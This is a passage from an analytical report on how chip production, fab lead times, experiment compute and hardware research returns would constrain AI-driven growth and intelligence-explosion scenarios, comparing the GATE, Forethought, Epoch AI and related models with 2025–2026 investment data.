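A rising price doesn't prevent computing power from growing without bound, so GATE has a separate physical limit. Chips turn the energy they use into heat, and the Earth can get rid of only so much heat without warming up. The usable part of the stock is

usable computing power = 1 ÷ (1/Q + 1/L)

where L is the limit. When the stock is small, nearly all of it is usable. When the stock equals L, half of it is, and however large the stock becomes, the usable part never exceeds L.

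Epoch AI calculates L by multiplying the highest efficiency that current chip technology could allow by the most energy that computing could use. That efficiency might eventually reach about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The Earth radiates very roughly 5 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and Epoch AI assumes computing could use 1% of that, or about 100 times as much energy as humanity now uses. The result is roughly 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Users can set the limit as low as 8.6 × 10³⁴, which corresponds to less efficient chips and today's energy use, or as high as 5 × 10⁴¹.

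The default limit is about 60 times the computation that full automation requires, even before any improvement in software, so it has little effect on when full automation arrives. If the stock started at 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, a high estimate for about 2023, and tripled every year, it would take more than 18 years to reach the limit. Power plants and grid connections could hold back computing much sooner, but GATE includes them only to the extent that the adjustment cost reflects them. Epoch AI lists electricity and chip manufacturing capacity among the constraints that this cost may not fully capture, and says that modelling them explicitly could substantially change when AI is deployed.

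### $25 trillion in the first year

The announcement of *GATE* reported that global investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even under assumptions Epoch AI considered conservative, the world could have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the model, economic growth during automation was 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year.

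Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that in GATE's default simulation the best level of investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, and the world economy grew by 23% in 2027. Growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. They called the model's early growth far too aggressive to be plausible and thought the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be right.

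The world saves about 27% of its output, so $25 trillion is nearly everything it invests in all kinds of capital. The planner is willing to spend this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do all their work. Automating that work even a year sooner is worth tens of trillions of dollars. Because the adjustment cost makes fast expansion expensive, a planner who foresees wanting a huge compute stock in ten years should begin now and spread out the purchases. According to Epoch AI, the investment comes before AI produces much of value, and the planner takes the money largely from ordinary capital.

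Much of the spending would go toward the higher price of expanding quickly. Suppose 10% of world output, or $11 trillion, is spent on hardware in the first year. By default, the model starts with 10²⁸ operations a year of computing power for running AI, which would cost $10 billion at the ordinary price. If that is the whole stock, the formula implies that $11 trillion would buy hardware worth about $43 billion, at roughly 250 times the ordinary price, and the stock would grow fivefold in a year. Spending $1.1 trillion instead would buy about half as much hardware.

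Epoch AI got 10²⁸ by dividing estimates of the world's total computing power by about ten, because AI could not use all of it. With a stock of 3 × 10²⁹, the higher of the two estimates, the planner would still pay about 23 times the ordinary price. The planner would pay 23 or 250 times the ordinary price only because doing so brings chips sooner. If fabs took a fixed time to build, paying more would not help, and the best level of spending on hardware in the first year would be far lower.

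Potlogea and Ho considered several reasons why nobody is investing $25 trillion a year. AI companies might capture only part of the benefits, or they might expect regulation or heavy taxes. The cost of automating physical tasks is uncertain, and people may be slow to believe in dramatic change. They didn't find any one explanation convincing, and took the gap between the model's figure and actual investment as at least some evidence that current investment is too low. They didn't list the difficulty of turning so much money into chips. The planner would spend about 45 times what the semiconductor industry earned in annual revenue when Davidson wrote. Part of the gap comes from a formula that lets companies expand faster than any chipmaker could supply them, so the gap is weak evidence about how much they should invest.

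### Investors with doubts

GATE has three optional add-ons that make its projections more cautious. The first reduces the returns to hardware and software research that the planner expects, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how much of the economy AI can automate. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

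Potlogea and Ho found that the research add-on barely changed investment in 2025, possibly because it reduces the expected returns to research but not to buying chips. They then added uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate all of them. Together, the two add-ons cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still more than $16 trillion, whereas Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024.

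With all three add-ons, the world economy grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that explosive growth is less sensitive to bottlenecks than they had thought. But none of the add-ons introduces a construction delay or changes the cost of expanding quickly, so we can learn little from the result about bottlenecks in chip production.

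A delay would also make investors' doubts matter more. In the simulation, the planner stops doubting as soon as AI passes 30% of tasks, and can then make up for earlier caution by paying to expand faster. Real investors who had waited for this evidence would have too few fabs under construction, and could do little about it for about two years. The add-on shows how uncertainty reduces early spending, but probably understates how much time would be lost as a result.

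### Outside tests and later changes

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode from empiricrafting, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that the world could overcome all the obstacles to expanding production in two years, and gave housing and clinical trials as examples. Benzell objected to the model's all-knowing planner because countries disagree about where to produce and competing AI labs duplicate each other's training runs. He suggested dividing the computing power for training by five to account for the five leading labs, although he thought this might delay AI by only a year.

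They also tried different settings in the online version. Changing the range of computing power over which automation takes place delayed the jump in growth from 2027 to 2028. Benzell then entered the most pessimistic values he could, and the simulated world economy still grew by 10% in 2030. He thought a useful model should at least allow for a future in which AI doesn't take off. They mainly criticised the assumptions about automation and the wider economy, so a better treatment of fabs would not answer most of their objections.

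Epoch AI warns users not to treat the results as its forecasts. It considers the model's numbers much less reliable than the general patterns, and some results may be errors by the program that searches for the planner's best choices. It lists the training requirement, the range over which automation takes place, and the returns to hardware and software research as the settings that matter most, but not adjustment costs. This list is Epoch AI's impression from using the model, and it hasn't published the sensitivity analysis it promised. The exponent and timescale might matter little because a planner with foresight can work around them by starting early. If so, a real delay could matter more than these two settings do.

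Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised GATE since its release. Epoch AI promised a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future" when it announced the model, and the documentation still describes the original version. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) mentions no new version. It describes GATE as having more than 40 settings, a "clunky" solution method and add-ons that can make the simulation unstable. Its author had the AI agent Claude Code rebuild the online version from the paper and the website, but the copy predicted much lower growth than the original. Epoch AI had shared the original code with only a few collaborators. Anyone else can change the exponent and the timescale on the website, but can't add a waiting time for fabs without rebuilding the model.

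## Forethought's three feedback loops: software, chip design and chip production

Davidson's cap and GATE's rising price both limit how quickly AI gets more chips. Neither limit would matter much if better software could achieve full automation on existing chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops that could produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the fabs and mine the raw materials.

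### Lags, returns and limits

| Loop | Main lag | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits, in orders of magnitude of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 5, plus 9 with all the sun's energy |

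Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the chances do not account for regulation or conflict. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. For software, their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research input, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At that estimate, doubling cumulative research makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, who complete the next doubling of research sooner. If the figure is below 1, each doubling of research takes longer than the one before.

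For chip technology, Forethought starts from the figure in Davidson's 2023 model, about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research input. That input includes laboratories and equipment, so AI that does only the cognitive work would achieve fewer than five doublings, though probably still more than one. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which is a return of 1, and any improvement in the robots' design pushes the return above 1. Forethought's estimated chance of acceleration rises to 75% with software and chip technology together and to 90% with all three loops.

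So chip production, the loop most likely to accelerate, is also the slowest. If chip output kept growing at Davidson's initial rate of 22% a year, compounded continuously, it would take 52 years to use up its five orders of magnitude of room for growth.

The limits are even less certain than the returns. The first AI as good as the best human experts might need 10²⁹ FLOP of training, while a person learns with the equivalent of roughly 10²⁴. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore gain five orders of magnitude, and Davidson and colleagues guess that software could gain another seven. Chip technology could gain six, but only about two of those are available with the current kind of chip.

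### Why the order matters

Better software can run on existing chips, and some improvements don't need a new training run. A new chip design can go into production within weeks if existing fabs can make it. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year, based on Nvidia's AI revenue, which had been doubling every 12 months. The compute stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would take less than eight months. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer to have an effect, because ASML must build the new machines and chipmakers must install them. Expanding chip production also requires waiting for more fabs and the tools to equip them.

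AI will probably automate software research first, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies can record how their own researchers work and train AI on the data. Chip engineers work at other companies, often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, and test their ideas in physical experiments. Building fabs also requires capable robots. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, it could train several new generations of AI before better chips arrived in large numbers.

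Davidson and colleagues consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In a gradual explosion, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only once AI and robots are expanding chip production. In a bumpy explosion, software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude, then progress slows until more and better chips arrive. In a rapid explosion, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI is able to shorten the delays in making chips and building fabs.

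Fab lags would matter a great deal in the gradual and bumpy scenarios. Davidson put the effective FLOP gap at about four orders of magnitude, so a software burst worth three might not cross it, depending on how far AI had already come when the burst began.

### Full automation on existing chips

The software-only argument starts when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The team includes Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

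They also calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With average estimates of the returns to AI research, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, so nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would be about 500 times as efficient as today and progress more than ten times as fast. In GATE, a fab takes 19 to 26 months to build, so one started on the first day would still be under construction. The same formula gives infinite progress after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that such models break down as progress approaches infinity, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

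Forethought's forecast of the size of the burst also holds computing power constant. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a chance of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase.

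The result depends on returns that are close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits progress into efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Both have to improve fast enough, because AI has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't, and if it is inefficient, it has too little computing power for the tasks it can do. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. A software explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Chan and colleagues note that estimates of the returns may be too high, because they come from years when fast growth in computing power made some of the software gains possible.

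*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats hardware and power as a limit on which AI abilities anyone can deploy, even after software has made them possible. In its illustration, AI far beyond human level needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows at a continuously compounded 25% a year. With no spare capacity at the start, supply would take about 18 years to grow that much. Fab lags could therefore delay the economic effects of full automation by much more than they delay full automation itself.

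### Experiments need chips too

Researchers learn what works in AI largely by training models and measuring the results. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would have plenty of ideas but little computing power to test each one.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort however many researchers there are.

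Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, its mix of computing power and people should follow

ln(research computing power ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power)

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, σ is high. Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and computing prices from the rental rates of graphics processors.

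The result was 2.58, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes. But as AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they make experiments and the largest run more efficient by the same proportion. This version gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

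Both versions start from the fact that a growing share of research costs went to computing power. One version uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell. If buyers spent a larger share on computing power because it was cheaper, they were substituting it for something else. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Since buyers spent a larger share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

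If σ is above 1, a software-only explosion is possible as long as returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit is partly automatic.

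The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold, though only by about one standard error.

### Can researchers get by with smaller experiments?

Epoch AI had already made the objection using an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to that version, and most of its points also apply to Whitfill and Wu's. It first calculates how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips, assuming labour and computing power have equal weight.

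| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible. Unlimited researchers of the highest ability could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every part of the software, options that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies typically varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more.

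Forethought argues that researchers might learn enough from ever smaller experiments instead of near-frontier ones. It adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. But the number of researchers and the total computing power for experiments also grew in those years. That growth may have made up for the loss, and computing power would not grow in a software-only explosion.

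Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. Computing power would then barely hold back the early stages of an explosion but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

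The question was still open in 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's estimates as the central empirical dispute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't help settle the question, because the model behind it leaves out experiments.

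OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a limit that may become more important as AI removes other limits. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the added computing power. Better evidence comes from the same month, when OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its new Astra model. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other work ready for those chips, though we can't tell how valuable it was.

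Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes large-scale research progress mostly to the tools and resources that determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. It lists chip fabrication as one possible limit on AI progress, but Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. If AI ever improves itself without people, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient algorithms.

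The AI evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

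METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, GATE's reviewer, in which software progress is proportional to

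labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If both inputs grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so it can't be used to judge whether Whitfill and Wu's first or second estimate is more accurate. But Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labour on the same chips makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much labour and ten times as many chips make it ten times as fast. A shortage of chips would then slow a software explosion but not cap it. New fabs could do little to relieve the shortage in the first two years. During that time, extra computing power for experiments would have to come from fabs already running or under construction, or from chips that AI companies now use to serve customers.

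## Epoch AI's lead-time forecast: waiting longer at each larger scale

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that the more computing power an AI company wants, the longer it has to wait, and that these waits will slow the growth of its compute stock. Their best guess is that a leading company's compute stock would reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030. They point out that GATE does not model such waits very explicitly.

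### Lead times by scale

Edelman and Ho measure lead time from planning a project for a new AI model to deploying the model. The lead time depends on what the company has to do to get its chips.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
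| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Buyers of tens of thousands of chips have to wait for delivery. To upgrade a fab, a chipmaker waits 12 to 18 months for machines, mostly from ASML, then installs them and ramps up production. A new fab takes four to five years, with about three for construction and the rest for permits and other preparation.

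Edelman and Ho sum up the table as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in investment. Much of that slope comes from the last row, where going from upgrading a fab to building a new one takes ten times the investment and adds about two and a half years. Between renting chips and upgrading a fab, investment rises a thousandfold and lead time rises by two years, or an average of eight months per tenfold increase. Elsewhere in the article, they give the figure as eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, without explaining the difference.

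So the scale at which new fabs become necessary matters a lot, and $300 billion is a loose estimate. Edelman and Ho reason that spending this much might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, whereas TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. But at about $30,000 each, $300 billion buys at most ten million H100s. Edelman and Ho also note that several AI companies may have to share TSMC's output, in which case new fabs would be needed sooner.

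### Investing in steps

Edelman and Ho think investors are far too unsure of the returns to order a thousandfold expansion all at once, which would let them wait only one time. The second phase of Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

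Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to expand in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time. Investors pay for each new step only after the company has deployed the AI from the last one and they have seen what it earns. Lead times grow with scale, so each step takes longer than the one before and the growth rate falls. GATE's planner can spend $25 trillion in the first year because the model includes no such uncertainty about what AI will earn.

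The forecast is about a company's total computing power, not its largest training run. Edelman and Ho thought companies could keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the chips. Training runs can also grow this way in Davidson's model.

### From 2030 to 2035

The starting point is OpenAI, which Edelman and Ho thought had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. They took the growth rate from OpenAI's annual spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Without any lengthening of lead times, reaching $1 trillion takes

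ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

which is late 2030 if the count starts in mid-2025.

One trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or about 1.8 tenfold increases. At one year per tenfold increase, lead times would be 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start. If OpenAI kept ordering on its old schedule and each delivery took correspondingly longer, it would reach $1 trillion 1.8 years late, in 2032. This accounts for all but three years of the forecast delay.

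Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate. They don't give a formula, but their date follows if each 2.2-fold expansion starts only after the previous one has delivered. Every expansion then takes the original year plus all the lead time added since 2025:

years for the next 2.2-fold expansion = 1 + log₁₀(S ÷ $15 billion)

Here S is the current stock. An expansion takes one year at $15 billion, two years at $150 billion and 2.8 years at $1 trillion. The average is 1.9 years, so the 5.3 expansions needed to grow from $15 billion to $1 trillion take about 10 years (5.3 × 1.9). Growth slows from 120% a year at $15 billion to about 50% at $150 billion and about 30% at $1 trillion.

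| How lead times affect growth | Delay in years | Stock reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | Late 2030 |
| Orders overlap, 1 year per tenfold increase | 1.8 | 2032 |
| Tenfold steps, each waiting for the last | 2.8 | 2033 |
| 2.2-fold steps, 1 year per tenfold increase | 4.9 | Late 2035 |
| 2.2-fold steps, 8 months per tenfold increase | 3.2 | Early 2034 |
| 2.2-fold steps, 4 months per tenfold increase | 1.6 | Mid-2032 |

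The five-year delay therefore depends on the steps being small and never overlapping. With the tenfold steps that Edelman and Ho describe, the company would face only two extra waits on the way to $1 trillion, of 1 year and 1.8 years. If the 2.2-fold steps were instead cut in half on a logarithmic scale, the company would go through the longer lead times twice as often, and the delay would be nearly ten years. That can't be right, because a company taking small steps has good reason to start one before the last is finished.

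The table lists a lead time of two to three years for an investment of $10–30 billion, yet OpenAI's spending more than doubled in one year, so it must already have been overlapping its projects in 2025. Even if the lead times are right, a delay of two to three years seems better supported than one of five. The delay would be shorter still if companies anticipated the longer waits and ordered earlier.

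### Ways to shorten the wait

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own forecast. Investors might not have to wait for a product's earnings if better benchmarks or scaling laws for economic productivity could predict them. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could put enormous sums into an "AI Manhattan Project" up front. Robots might eventually speed up construction, and AI might improve the designs. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, and think they may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

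These remedies would help data centres more than fabs. xAI could finish its data centre in 122 days partly because the chips already existed. Early permits could take a year or more off a new fab's lead time, but the fab would still have to be built, and even upgrading a fab means waiting for ASML's machines. Edelman and Ho say there is little evidence on how much extra spending can shorten lead times, and this trade-off between money and time is behind GATE's adjustment cost.

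Evidence on the investors is easier to find, and it goes against the forecast. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion, much of which lenders had committed before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips, and lenders release it in roughly 16 stages. Each stage depends on the delivery of equipment, not on what the previous stage earned.

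The lenders did want protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the chip debt, and Google supports the data centre leases. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee asked for 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, partly because they would also be repaid last. Such guarantees may be harder to find for $1 trillion. Still, Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, so investors learned about returns much faster than the forecast assumed.

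The steps have also become larger. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a single campus with five times the power capacity of all the data centres it was using at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). By then, it had reportedly raised its projected spending on computing through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*).

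### The record up to late 2026

The calculation that leads to 2035 implies that OpenAI's stock doubles in the first year after the forecast and grows 1.7-fold in the second. Spending has sped up instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed spending as growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

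The starting figure of $15 billion also looks low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, including buildings, so 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $72 billion. If the same calculation starts from $72 billion, with 2.2-fold growth and lead times lengthening from there, the $1 trillion date moves from 2035 to early 2031.

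OpenAI's plans would reach $1 trillion sooner. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses 12 gigawatts at the end of that year as an illustration. That capacity would be worth about $460 billion. If it then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as the plan implies, its value would pass $1 trillion in late 2028, two years before even the forecast's trend without delays. The date would be somewhat later if the cost of buildings were left out, and data centres often open late.

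Data centres have so far been built faster than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years, but GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The record for a single site rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months.

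The evidence from chip shipments is less clear. New computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the 2023 rate, but that slowdown came before the forecast and followed an exceptional surge in demand after ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter ending in July 2026. Meanwhile, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

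OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational total at the end of 2025. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by a steady rate of about 70% a year. That is much slower than the growth in OpenAI's budget, and it also shows no sign of the lengthening waits. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling it only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

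The record is therefore evidence against what the forecast says about investors and data centres. It hardly tests the longest lead time, which is for building new fabs, because AI chips could still be made on advanced wafers that would otherwise go to phones and PCs. If a new fab takes four to five years, one that a chipmaker began planning when the forecast came out would open in late 2029 or 2030.

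## Returns to chip research: the estimate from GPU prices

Better chips add computing power without new fabs, as long as existing production lines can make them. Davidson's model and GATE both use the falling price of computation on graphics processors (GPUs) to estimate how much chips improve when the world spends more on research. But a sudden increase in research spending speeds up progress far more in Davidson's model than in GATE.

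### The research equation

In *GATE*, hardware price-performance improves according to

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware buys, R is annual spending on hardware research, and θ (theta) is a constant that makes the equation match recent progress. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much a bigger budget speeds up progress right away. If λ is 1, doubling the budget doubles the pace. λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and companies run out of the best people to hire. The exponent φ (phi) sets how much harder progress becomes as chips improve and the easy ideas run out.

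Suppose research spending grows at a steady rate. Progress is steady only if the two changing terms cancel out, so R^λ has to grow as fast as H^φ. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R and the second at φ times the growth rate of H, which gives the long-run rule

growth rate of H = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ ÷ φ is the return to hardware research, meaning the number of times price-performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research spending. It determines progress over decades. Over a few years, λ matters more because chips have not yet improved enough for φ to slow progress much. Historical growth rates can reveal the ratio but not λ and φ separately, because many pairs of values have the same ratio.

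### Dividing one growth rate by another

Davidson estimated the return by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research spending | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
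| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The spending figures come from data that Bloom, Jones and colleagues assembled for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). The data cover chipmakers and equipment makers around the world, and the version Davidson used counts only the share of each company's research that appears, from its patents, to be about semiconductors. Davidson adjusted the figures for inflation and extended them past 2015 by assuming that recent growth continued. For the first three rows, he read the price of computation in 1970, 2008 and 2018 off a chart in Cotra's Bio Anchors report. The GPU row uses Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years.

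He chose 5.2 as his median. The range of 4.3 to 7.1 is the variation between periods, not a margin of error. Each row is a single ratio, so it can't separate the effect of chip research from that of other things that improved steadily over the same years, such as materials science or manufacturing experience. The price of a GPU also includes the seller's profit, so a price drop caused by stronger competition would look like better research.

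The choice of input matters even more. Davidson notes that total semiconductor research may be too broad a measure for AI chips, at least in the short run. If the relevant input were Nvidia's own research spending, which grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, the return would be about 2 instead of 5.2. On the output side, Epoch AI found that the price-performance of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, which would raise the return from 5.2 to about 6.2.

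### Why 88% growth takes more than a decade

In Davidson's model, spending on researchers and equipment for hardware research grows at 17% a year after the "wake-up", when the world grasps how much AI could earn. He based this on cases such as American civilian research after the Second World War and research at the toolmaker ASML from 2016 to 2021, both of which grew at 17% a year. Space research grew at 36% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but from a small base. Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 8% or above 35%.

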